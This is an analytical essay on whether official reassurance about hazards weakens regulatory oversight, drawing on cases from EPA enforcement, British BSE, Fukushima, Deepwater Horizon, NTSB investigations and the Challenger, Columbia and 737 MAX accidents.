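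Enforcement fell more sharply in Trump's second term. Sellers, Barrett and colleagues (2026) report in *Making America Polluted Again* that 14 of 24 measures of EPA enforcement in 2025 were at their weakest or second weakest since 2005. Inspections under the main law on toxic chemicals fell by 36% in one year. The Environmental Integrity Project, a watchdog group, counted only 16 legal actions against polluters (KUOW, *Trump's EPA issues record low legal actions against polluters, watchdog group finds*). The group also found that a few measures had risen, including enforcement of drinking water standards (KPBS, 2026).

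The EPA disputes that its enforcement has declined. In Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden*, the agency presents its results as better than the previous administration's. Cynthia Giles, who ran EPA enforcement under Obama, replied that cases from the Biden years produced 99% of the civil penalties that courts imposed in fiscal 2025. Both sets of figures could be correct. Penalties come long after the inspections that lead to them, so they would be among the last measures to show a decline.

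This evidence does not isolate the effect of reassurance either. In EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Directs Enforcement Resources to Align with Executive Orders*, the agency's head told staff that enforcement must no longer "shut down energy production". That instruction gave them a reason to bring fewer cases whether or not they believed the president's public statements about pollution.

Less enforcement did not always mean more pollution. Legal Planet reports that American air kept getting cleaner through most of the decline in enforcement. It suggests this may be because the EPA chose its cases better, states and citizens' groups also sue polluters, and firms care about their reputations.

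### Studies of words alone

Eshbaugh‐Soha (2008), in *The Impact of Presidential Speeches on the Bureaucracy*, comes closest to testing the effect of presidents' words separately from their other tools. He coded presidents' speeches on civil rights as positive or negative and compared them with the number of criminal cases that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division filed. Positive speeches increased the number of cases, but negative ones had no effect. He attributes the lack of effect partly to officials' freedom to resist a president who opposes their agency's core task.

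If the same held for safety agencies, presidents could increase oversight by warning of a danger but could not reduce it by playing the danger down. That would count against the claim that official reassurance reduces oversight. But civil rights lawyers may be unusually committed to their work, and presidents who praised civil rights may also have appointed people who would have brought more cases anyway. The finding that negative speeches had no effect is also weaker evidence if presidents rarely made them.

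ProMarket's *War on Drugs* describes another case in which alarming words increased enforcement. Francesco Barilari and Diego Zambiasi found that Ronald Reagan's and George H. W. Bush's campaign speeches about drugs led to more arrests of Black Americans. Candidates don't command local police, so the speeches must have worked through beliefs or public pressure.

What a regulator says publicly can also change what companies do. From 2009, OSHA sent local and trade media a press release about any workplace fined at least $40,000 for violations. A workplace fined $39,000 is probably much like one fined $41,000, except that only the second gets the publicity. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to estimate how the publicity affected other workplaces, and found that they complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210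 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release.

The number assumes, among other things, that about 311 inspections of workplaces in the same industry within 31 miles follow a typical release, as Johnson explained in Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*. A release would have less effect if there were fewer such workplaces nearby. His evidence suggests that employers complied to avoid costly reactions from workers, and the American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect.

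Johnson's study is evidence that official statements can change behaviour, but it doesn't show that reassurance has an equal effect in the opposite direction. Each release named an employer and described violations that inspectors had found, which is much more concrete than a minister's view that an industry is safe. The releases also changed the behaviour of firms, whereas the claim about reassurance concerns the behaviour of the authorities. The study most directly implies that an agency that stops publicising violations may lose compliance even if it carries out as many inspections as before.

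No published study appears to isolate how reassurance about a physical danger affects oversight of that danger. To do so, researchers would need monthly enforcement data and many reassuring statements whose timing was unrelated to budgets, elections or changes of leadership. Foreign accidents might help, because officials do not choose when they have to comment on them. But an accident abroad also prompts inspectors to look for the same fault at home, which would increase oversight at the same time as the reassurance might reduce it.

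### British beef

The best evidence that official reassurance reduces oversight comes from bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease". British vets identified this fatal brain disease of cattle in 1986. In 1989 an expert committee led by the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood judged that the risk to humans was remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgment was wrong. In November that year the government banned the riskiest parts of cattle, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food.

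British ministers told the public that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. By the time the BSE Inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in 2000, more than 80 people were dead or thought to be dying. The inquiry concluded that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk was remote, but that its campaign of reassurance had been a mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* recounts the inquiry's view that officials had followed a policy of "sedation" to prevent consumer panic and protect beef exports.

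Meanwhile slaughterhouses were breaking the rules. Andrew Fleetwood, a former senior government vet, told the inquiry of "widespread and flagrant infringement", The Independent reported. In November 1995, according to Hansard, a minister told Parliament that inspectors had found 17 carcases with spinal cord still attached. Staff had removed the cord before any of the carcases left the premises, but the minister called the failures potentially serious and asked for twice as many unannounced visits.

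By April 1996 the count of failures had reached 25, and Hansard (1996) compares it with more than 2 million cattle slaughtered. That comparison gives a reassuring rate of 1 failure in 80,000 only because it includes the carcases that went unchecked. Inspectors made occasional visits and could have examined only a small share of the 2 million. If they looked at 1 in 100, the failure rate among the carcases they saw was 1 in 800.

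Official reassurance can weaken enforcement through inspectors' own beliefs. After hearing many of the people involved, the Phillips inquiry found that the government had not explained the possible risk to humans to those who had to carry out and enforce the BSE precautions. It also found that these people were less rigorous because many of them believed BSE was no threat to human life. A slaughterman who has heard on television that beef is perfectly safe, for example, may well take less care to remove every scrap of spinal cord.

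The timing gives less support to the idea that reassurance weakened oversight. Nobody has shown that enforcement was once strict and then declined as ministers reassured the public. It seems to have been weak from early on, when local authorities were in charge. The failures came to light after a new national body, the Meat Hygiene Service, took over in April 1995 and government vets made unannounced visits. Oversight then increased, although reassurance continued. Sir Kenneth Calman, the government's chief medical officer, learned in October 1995 that the ban was not working, and told the agriculture minister the next month that he was no longer convinced beef was safe, according to Farmers Weekly's *Abattoirs and farmers flouted BSE rules*. In December the prime minister, John Major, still told Parliament there was no scientific evidence that people could catch BSE.

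Regulatory capture could also explain the weak enforcement, since the same ministry was responsible for both farmers' interests and meat safety. The inquiry concluded that the ministry had no policy of favouring producers over consumers. But officials wanted to protect exports, which gave them a reason both to reassure the public and to avoid the publicity that strict enforcement would have brought. The BSE case therefore supports the claim that reassurance can keep people from enforcing a new rule as strictly as intended, which is more modest than the claim that reassurance reduces oversight.

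### Fukushima

In Japan, reassurance seems to have made it harder for authorities to act on new evidence. Officials and electricity companies had told the public for decades that severe accidents would not happen at Japanese reactors, a belief many Japanese later called the "safety myth". The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) that a widespread assumption of this kind was a major factor in the disaster. Operators accepted the assumption, and neither regulators nor the government challenged it.

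A commission of the Japanese parliament under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa had gone further in 2012. It called the accident man-made and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant. The commission described several occasions on which the authorities could have demanded more:

- Regulators told operators that they did not need to plan for a long loss of all power, because it was so unlikely. They then asked the operators to write the justification. American regulators had required plants to prepare for a loss of power since 1988.
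- By 2006 the regulators and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off its electricity. The regulators did not make TEPCO fix the problem.
- Regulators told operators in 2006 to check their plants against new earthquake guidelines. TEPCO was due to finish in 2009 but had privately put the date back to 2016.

In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, where the reactor buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. The company asked for more research and did not raise its defences. It gave the regulator that figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck.

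The commission thought that regulators had been reluctant to write new rules because they had committed themselves to the idea that the plants were safe. In October 2012, an internal reform group at TEPCO admitted the company had feared that new precautions against severe accidents would make local people think the existing plants were dangerous and would help the anti-nuclear movement.

This is unusually direct evidence of motive, but the case doesn't separate the effects of reassurance from those of regulatory capture. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it relied on the companies for expertise. It might have been just as lenient if nobody had reassured the public. The reassurance also went on for so long that there is no earlier period for comparison. The companies helped create the myth, so the reassurance may itself have been a product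 of capture. But once the myth existed, it gave regulators and companies a separate reason to avoid visible improvements.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 2 April 2010 President Obama defended his plan to open more of the American coast to drilling. He said that oil rigs today "generally don't cause spills" because they are technologically very advanced. Eighteen days later the Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in American history.

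Obama's remark cannot have caused the weak oversight that preceded the accident. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had approved the well's exploration plan a year earlier without a detailed environmental review. Since 1991 it had considered requiring companies to adopt safety management systems, but it had left them voluntary. Inspectors last visited the rig on 1 April, the day before Obama spoke.

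The agency also had too few inspectors. An Interior Department review in September 2010 counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf, or one for every 55 facilities. The Pacific coast had 5 inspectors for 23 facilities, or about one for every five. Nobody had claimed that Gulf rigs were ten times safer than Pacific ones, so the difference is very unlikely to reflect a deliberate judgement about danger.

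The rival explanations fit this case better. The same agency collected billions of dollars a year from the companies it regulated, which gave it an interest in more drilling. Some of its staff had accepted gifts from the industry. Companies resisted stricter rules, while regulators and presidents of both parties wanted the oil.

Obama's remark is better evidence of a belief already common in government and industry than of a cause of the explosion, and critics who treat it as a cause have the order of events wrong. He said in May that he had been wrong to think the oil companies were ready for a worst-case spill. An earlier version of the same belief could have influenced the agency in the 1990s and 2000s, but showing this would require tracing particular decisions to it.

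### Why aviation is different

Officials often tell people that flying is the safest way to travel, yet aviation is among the most closely supervised industries in the world. After a crash in February 2009, no American passenger airliner had another that killed more than one person until January 2025. During that period, the FAA responded to the 2009 crash with stricter rules on pilots' rest and experience. Airlines still had to inspect their aircraft on schedule, and federal investigators still examined incidents in which nobody died.

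Aviation shows that reassurance does not always weaken oversight. There are several plausible reasons why it didn't in this case. Airlines lose business when a competitor's crash makes passengers afraid to fly, so they have a strong interest in keeping the whole industry safe. Accident investigators work for a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, and can criticise the FAA in public. Aviation also produces enough data for people to notice many problems before they become accidents.

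The content of the reassurance may also matter. People who say that flying is safe usually mean that trained pilots, certified aircraft and constant checks make it safe. That message gives an inspector no reason to skip a check. But a minister who says that a disease cannot infect people implies that precautions against it are unnecessary. Ministers during the BSE crisis often mixed the two messages. They said that beef was safe because of the ban on offal, but undermined that message by also saying that there was no evidence of any danger to humans.

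This distinction is a hypothesis based on few cases, and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents show that aviation oversight can fail despite these advantages. A researcher could test the hypothesis by sorting official statements into those that credit the controls and those that deny the hazard, then comparing how enforcement changes after each kind.

### When reassurance does good

Official reassurance can be accurate, and withholding it can cause deaths. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this shift caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year, about six times the number of people aboard the four hijacked planes. An official who had persuaded these travellers that flying was still safer than driving would have saved lives without any need for inspectors to be less vigilant.

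British ministers also had reasons to fear panic over beef. Many farming families depended on the trade, and scientists did not know whether people could catch the disease. The risk to each person turned out to be small. Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, the human form, has killed 178 people in Britain, about 1 in 340,000 of the population at the time. Tests on stored tissue suggest, however, that as many as 1 in 2,000 may carry the abnormal protein. Ministers could not have known in 1990 that the death toll would be this low, and some scientists still thought in the late 1990s that it might reach hundreds of thousands.

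Officials could have avoided panic without sounding certain or leaving slaughterhouses uninformed. A minister could have said that the risk was probably very small, that nobody could yet be sure, and that the offal ban was there in case the experts were wrong. Some people would have stopped eating beef, but slaughterhouse workers would have known why they had to remove every piece of spinal cord, and the government would have had less to retract in March 1996.

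## How accident investigations lead to new safety rules

Much of what the public knows about the failures over British beef and at Fukushima comes from inquiries held afterwards. Investigators can compare officials' statements with their memos and inspection records, which few people do while an industry is running smoothly. Whether an inquiry improves anything depends on who investigates, what evidence they can demand and what the regulator does with their advice.

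### How a standing investigation body works

The United States has a permanent agency for investigating transport accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Congress created it within the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it fully independent in 1974. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* explains that Congress separated the two because the department writes and enforces safety rules, so investigators who worked there might have to criticise their own employer if an accident exposed faults in those rules or their enforcement. The president nominates the NTSB's five board members for five-year terms, and the Senate confirms them.

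According to the NTSB's guide *The Investigative Process*, the agency tries to finish an investigation within 12 to 24 months. A major one runs roughly as follows:

1. Investigators go to the site, examine the wreckage, read the recorders and maintenance logs, and interview witnesses. The NTSB can compel testimony by subpoena and take it under oath in a public hearing.
2. Companies and agencies with relevant expertise join as "parties" and help to establish the facts. They check the factual reports for accuracy before the NTSB publishes them.
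3. NTSB staff analyse the facts and draft the final report without the parties, who may submit their own view of the cause for the public record.
4. The board votes in public on the probable cause and on safety recommendations.
5. Staff track each recommendation until the NTSB closes it, which usually takes several years, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

The NTSB completed 1,436 reports in 2025. Its board adopted only 18 of them, and senior staff approved the rest. If a danger is urgent, the NTSB can issue recommendations before it finishes investigating.

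The parties to an NTSB investigation often include the company whose product failed. The NTSB's *The Party System* explains that an agency with about 400 employees needs outside expertise. The FAA is a party to aviation investigations by law, even when its own oversight is in question. To limit the conflict of interest, the NTSB bars lawyers from participating and keeps the parties out of the analysis. Critics cited in AVweb's *NTSB Accident Investigations* say the process excludes victims' families and their lawyers, may miss contributing causes and too often blames the pilot. The complaint about exclusion is hard to dismiss, because a manufacturer can influence which facts investigators notice while the people suing it have to wait for the report.

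Investigators look for causes and leave liability to the courts. The National Transportation Safety Board's findings of probable cause are inadmissible there, and if an accident turns out to be a crime, the police or the Federal Bureau of Investigation takes over. This separation makes it easier for a mechanic to admit a mistake, although the facts investigators publish can still help someone build a lawsuit.

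### How many recommendations regulators adopt

The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, as Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work* points out. It has issued more than 15,700 since 1967 and closed over 13,000, and it counts 82% of the closed ones as implemented.

That percentage leaves out recommendations that are still open, so a regulator that delays does less damage to the figure than one that refuses. The NTSB's numbers for 2025 show how much this matters:

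| Recipient | Closed, acceptable action | Closed, unacceptable action | Still open, unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |

*Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) describes a journalism centre's finding that the railway regulator had acted on only 5 of 81 NTSB recommendations. The regulator still had a perfect year when measured by the share of recommendations closed.

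A regulator can be right to refuse an NTSB recommendation, because the NTSB can ask for whatever would prevent an accident, while the regulator generally has to justify the cost of a new rule. In one case it closed in 2025, the NTSB had asked the FAA to define "aerial photography" more narrowly, because operators could use the term to claim an exemption from stricter rules. The FAA refused, preferring to keep its discretion. The NTSB could only record its disagreement and publish the FAA's reasons beside its own.

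The percentage also excludes changes that people make without a formal recommendation. The NTSB counted 356 of these in 2025. For example, investigators could not establish why a streetcar operator near Boston had passed a double red signal, because the streetcar had no camera. The transit authority then began fitting cameras to its whole fleet.

### One-off commissions

Governments often appoint a special commission after a disaster that raises larger questions than a standing body usually handles. The commission's members may include scientists, politicians and local residents, and they can ask whether the regulator should exist in its present form. They are also less likely than members of a standing body to have worked with the industry before.

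The drawback of a commission is that it breaks up after it reports, so no staff remain to write to the regulator five years later or to compare the accident with the next one. A permanent body can repeat a recommendation each time another accident shows the same fault.

Either kind of investigation can lead to four different changes:

- **The threshold.** The authority permits less risk, or sets a limit where it had none.
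- **The estimate.** Analysts have to include failures that they used to leave out.
- **The decision-maker.** A different body grants permission, or an operator needs permission for the first time.
- **The reporting.** Operators have to record or disclose events that they could previously keep to themselves.

One might expect a disaster to make people demand a stricter threshold. Three well-known investigations suggest that the other changes are more common.

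### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, the pumps that fed water to a reactor's steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. The operators thought the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Two weeks later, President Jimmy Carter set up a 12-member commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny. The commission had six months to investigate, and its staff took more than 150 formal depositions and interviews.

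The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *The Need for Change* (1979), blamed attitudes more than equipment. One senior NRC official used the word "mindset" five times in ten minutes of testimony. Reactors had run for years without evidence that they had hurt any member of the public, and the belief that they were sufficiently safe "grew into a conviction". Regulators and companies had come to equate compliance with safety. They also assumed that operators could only help in an emergency, so they paid too little attention to how people might make one worse.

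The commission also found that thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor system, wrote a memo about operators who had wrongly turned off emergency cooling in an earlier incident. He warned that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident in other circumstances and urged the company to send out clear instructions, but no new instructions followed.

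The commissioners declined to say how safe is "safe enough", which they considered a political question. They recommended that, in borderline cases, the regulator presume in favour of a safety improvement unless its cost clearly outweighed the benefit. This rule resembles the British ALARP test and needs no numerical limit. The NRC replied that it was prepared to write an explicit policy on its safety philosophy and on trading safety against cost. That policy became the numerical safety goals of 1986, so the accident led to a threshold seven years later, although the commission had not proposed one.

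Other changes came sooner. The NRC set up an office to analyse operating experience, and in 1983 it rewrote its rules on which events plants must report. The commission wanted analysts to pay more attention to combinations of small failures. The NRC made increasing use of probabilistic risk assessment, and in 1988 it asked every plant to search for its own vulnerabilities to severe accidents.

The commission had less success in changing how the NRC is led. It wanted to replace the five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter strengthened the chairman's powers instead, and the NRC still has five commission seats.

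### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas condensate leaked and exploded. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into the connected pipelines, which fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 men.

Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that the platform's permit system, which should have told the night shift about the missing valve, had not worked properly for some time. The Department of Energy regulated offshore safety while promoting oil production. One of its inspectors had visited the platform the month before the accident and found little wrong. Cullen concluded that such visits were too superficial to test how the company managed safety.

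Cullen's 1990 report made 106 recommendations. The government accepted them all and moved responsibility for offshore safety to HSE. From 1992, operators could not run an installation unless HSE had accepted its safety case. Chemical plants on land had submitted similar documents since the 1980s, so Cullen was mostly extending an existing method to a new industry. HSE also began a database of oil and gas leaks.

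After Piper Alpha, HSE kept its general limit on risk to workers but added a figure for refuges on offshore platforms. Many of the men had died in the accommodation block, waiting for a rescue that smoke and fire made impossible. In its guidance, HSE now expected each platform to have a refuge that accidents would overwhelm no more than about once in 1,000 years.

British waters have not had another platform disaster on that scale, but this is weak evidence that safety cases work, because such disasters were always rare. The leak database is more informative. It shows that serious leaks became much less common between the 1990s and the 2010s, although production from the ageing fields also fell.

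### The Titan submersible

On 18 June 2023 the Titan, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull, imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. Its operator, OceanGate, took paying passengers but called them "mission specialists" and called the craft a research vessel. *Titan Tragedy Spurs Sweeping Safety Overhaul* (Schuler, 2025) reports that these labels allowed the company to avoid the inspections that passenger vessels need. No independent body had certified the hull.

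The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) calls the deaths preventable. Hull sensors had recorded signs of damage during the 2022 expedition, but OceanGate did not investigate these signs properly or do any preventive maintenance before the next season. The board also criticised what it called a toxic workplace culture, and an ineffective process for protecting whistleblowers. The NTSB's separate report, *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), faulted the company's engineering process. According to The Maritime Executive, the NTSB found that OceanGate had not properly analysed how long the hull would last.

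The Coast Guard's board made 17 recommendations. It wanted to end the research designation for submersibles, require independent bodies to check designs against recognised standards, make operators submit dive plans in advance and add Coast Guard staff who understand novel craft. None of the main recommendations sets a permitted chance of death per dive. Such a limit would have helped little in 2023, because OceanGate did not have to show anyone that it met one. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* made six recommendations and also concentrated on oversight and standards.

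This inquiry was less independent than the NTSB model requires, because the Coast Guard regulates vessels and its Commandant decides which of the board's recommendations to adopt. The board still criticised the rules its own service enforced. It was also more willing than the NTSB to assign blame. Schuler reports that it would have referred OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, for possible prosecution if he had not died in the accident.

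### Whether the number changes least

| | Three Mile Island | Piper Alpha | Titan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | First numerical goals, seven years later | Limit for workers unchanged, new figure for refuges | No figure in the main recommendations |
| Estimate | More study of small failures and human error | Safety case for every installation | Independent checks of design (proposed) |
| Decision-maker | Stronger chairman, same commission | HSE replaces the Department of Energy | Coast Guard inspection in place of an exemption (proposed) |
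| Reporting | New rules on reportable events | Database of leaks | Dive plans, clearer handling of whistleblowers' complaints (proposed) |

No authority tightened an existing numerical threshold in these cases. But an authority wrote a new one after two of them, and Japan's new nuclear regulator also agreed on numerical goals in 2013, after Fukushima. The cases suggest that accidents rarely change an existing threshold, though they can prompt a government to adopt its first. Three famous accidents cannot establish how common this is. A researcher could test it better by sorting the NTSB's thousands of recommendations into the four kinds.

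Regulators have a good reason to leave the risk limit unchanged after an accident. Suppose a country's reactors have run for 500 reactor-years and had one meltdown. At 95% confidence, that record is consistent with a meltdown rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90 per reactor per year. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the accident doesn't prove that the reactors exceeded it, let alone that the limit was too lenient. But investigators may find that a stuck valve and a confused crew can melt a core, and that nobody had included this combination in the risk calculation.

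Correcting a risk estimate can also force safety improvements when the limit stays the same. A plant with a calculated risk of 1 in 20,000 meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. If analysts then include operator errors, which add another 1 in 10,000, the total rises to 1.5 in 10,000, and the plant has to reduce its risk or close.

### What investigations cannot do

An investigation starts after people have been hurt, and the industry usually keeps operating during it. In January 2024, leaking gas destroyed a house in Jackson, Mississippi, and killed one person. Three days later, another leak caused an explosion less than a mile away. Over the next 15 months, the gas company found 2,206 underground leaks in the city. Neither explosion could have shown how widespread the leaks were, but the company could have looked for them before anyone died.

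Hindsight also affects how we read the Babcock & Wilcox memo, which would look less damning if engineers there had written many equally urgent memos about dangers that never materialised. Kemeny's commission acknowledged a related weakness, that it had studied only one accident at one plant. It applied its conclusions to the nuclear industry only to the extent that the institutions it had examined were typical.

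Investigators may finish their report without learning how severe the accident was. When the commission on the Three Mile Island accident reported, nobody had seen inside the damaged reactor. Engineers lowered cameras into it in 1982, and later work showed that about half the core had melted.

Countries do not always learn from each other's accidents either. Safety management systems were still voluntary on American rigs when the Deepwater Horizon exploded, 20 years after the Cullen report.

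Investigators can only study accidents that leave survivors with the time, money and institutions to investigate them, so the record cannot include the worst kind. An authority that sets a risk threshold for such an accident has to rely on calculations, smaller accidents and near misses, and it could never check whether these were a good guide.

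## What aerospace investigations found about stated and actual risk

Aerospace is one of the few fields where people can check a stated risk against later experience. Its vehicles fly often enough to build a record, and after an accident investigators usually recover flight data, wreckage and internal memos. In five cases from American spaceflight and aviation, investigators could compare what officials believed about a danger with the evidence the officials' organisations already held.

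### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle that ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' figure, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

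Estimates for single components differed as widely. For the main engines, NASA's engineers estimated a 1 in 300 chance of a disastrous failure, an engineer at the manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000, and NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000. A range safety official who studied about 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets found that roughly 1 in 25 had failed. Feynman wrote that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but that even 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable with the technology of the time.

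Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to assure the government of success and keep its funding, or they may have sincerely believed it, which would mean they hardly communicated with their engineers. NASA had no full risk calculation to check the figure against. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) links the accident to the agency's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis, and quotes Will Willoughby, its former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything".

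The evidence of danger came from the booster rockets, whose joints relied on pairs of rubber O-rings to hold back hot gas. Engineers first found an eroded ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for no erosion. Some at NASA argued that because the gas had eaten only a third of the way through a ring, the joint had a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the joint to a bridge built to carry a certain load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has no safety factor. In April 1985 a primary ring failed to seal and the gas damaged its backup. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight up to and including Challenger.

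The night before the launch, the forecast was for temperatures below freezing. In a teleconference with NASA, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest any joint had been at an earlier launch. NASA's booster managers challenged the evidence. During a break, a senior Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its objection. The officials who gave final approval never heard about the dispute. GAO, the audit office of Congress, later summarised the commission's view that some NASA managers tended to resolve serious problems internally instead of telling their superiors.

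Thiokol's engineers had made their case badly. When they discussed temperature, they looked mainly at the flights with damaged rings, which included warm launches as well as cold ones. The commission added the undamaged flights:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damaged O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission chose where to divide the table after seeing the data. But the engineers also had a physical reason to worry, since cold rubber is stiffer and slower to seal a gap.

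NASA stopped flying for 32 months. It added a third O-ring and heaters to the joints and set up a safety office outside the shuttle programme. A committee of the National Research Council spent 14 months auditing how the agency assessed the shuttle's risks and recommended more use of quantitative methods.

The shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two of them, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million. If the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had been right, it would have been 39%.

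Even the engineers may have been optimistic about the early flights. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, NASA analysts used 30 years of experience to recalculate the risk of each earlier mission, and put it at about 1 in 9 for the first flights. According to collectSPACE, they concluded that the shuttle had since become ten times safer. The programme's manager, John Shannon, said there had been no way to know the real risk at the time. He has a point about the 1 in 9 risk, because engineers discovered many of the faults only by flying, but that doesn't excuse the estimate of 1 in 100,000, which contradicted what NASA already knew about rockets.

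The retrospective figure may be too high. If the risk was 1 in 9 on the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on the next fifteen, the chance of completing all 24 safely was about 7%. NASA may have been lucky, or the analysts may have given too much weight to the faults they knew had later proved deadly.

### Columbia

By the time NASA lost its second shuttle, in February 2003, its stated risk was much more realistic. A 1995 assessment had estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 145 per flight, which was consistent with one loss in the 112 flights before Columbia's last mission. This time NASA misjudged one hazard, the insulating foam that fell off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch.

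NASA's original requirements said that nothing should strike the shuttle hard enough to damage it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Technicians repaired the dents between flights, and managers came to treat foam as a maintenance problem. Managers had a more worrying analysis from 1990, in which the engineers Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck estimated for NASA that damage to the heat-resistant tiles made up about a tenth of the risk of losing a shuttle. They named debris from the tank's insulation as one cause of such damage.

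In October 2002, a large piece of foam dented one of the shuttle's boosters. Managers did not class this as an in-flight anomaly, a label that would have forced them to deal with the cause more urgently. They asked for a study instead and later postponed its deadline until after Columbia's mission. The shuttle flew again in November, and Columbia launched on 16 January 2003.

Film of the launch showed foam from the same part of the tank hitting Columbia's left wing. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but managers did not pursue the requests. Analysts estimated the damage with a model that engineers had calibrated on pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. Managers also thought a crew could do nothing about a damaged wing in orbit, so pictures seemed pointless. The board later concluded that NASA might have been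 able to launch another shuttle to rescue the crew, at considerable risk, if it had known about the hole in the wing early enough.

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had struck its left wing during launch. When the accident investigation board had a piece of foam fired at a wing panel, it made a hole about 40 centimetres across. The board blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. Before a launch, engineers normally had to show that the shuttle was safe to fly. Once Columbia was in orbit, managers expected them to show that it was unsafe, which they could hardly do without the images of the wing that they had requested but never received.

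After the Columbia accident, NASA removed the foam ramp that had broken off, gave crews a camera boom to inspect the heat shield in orbit, and planned rescue flights. On the next mission, in July 2005, another large piece of foam came off a different part of the tank, and NASA waited almost a year before flying again. President George W. Bush had already decided to retire the shuttle once it finished assembling the International Space Station. That decision limited the remaining risk more surely than any repair because it capped the number of flights.

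### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, which entered service in May 2017, had new software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. If the sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down unnecessarily. Boeing rated this in normal flight as a "major" failure because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it in time. The FAA allows a major failure to be 10,000 times more likely than a catastrophic one, for which the limit is one in a billion. Partly because of this rating, MCAS could rely on a single sensor.

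Boeing had evidence that it was unsafe to assume pilots would react to an unwanted activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, within the four seconds assumed in FAA guidance. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and called the result catastrophic. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents, but the staff found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful without redoing its analysis of combined failures. It also assumed that repeated unwanted activations would be no worse than one.

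The FAA was poorly placed to notice because it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. It had also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and that December its engineers estimated the risk of keeping the aircraft in service. Even assuming only 1 pilot in 100 would fail to react correctly, they projected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS.

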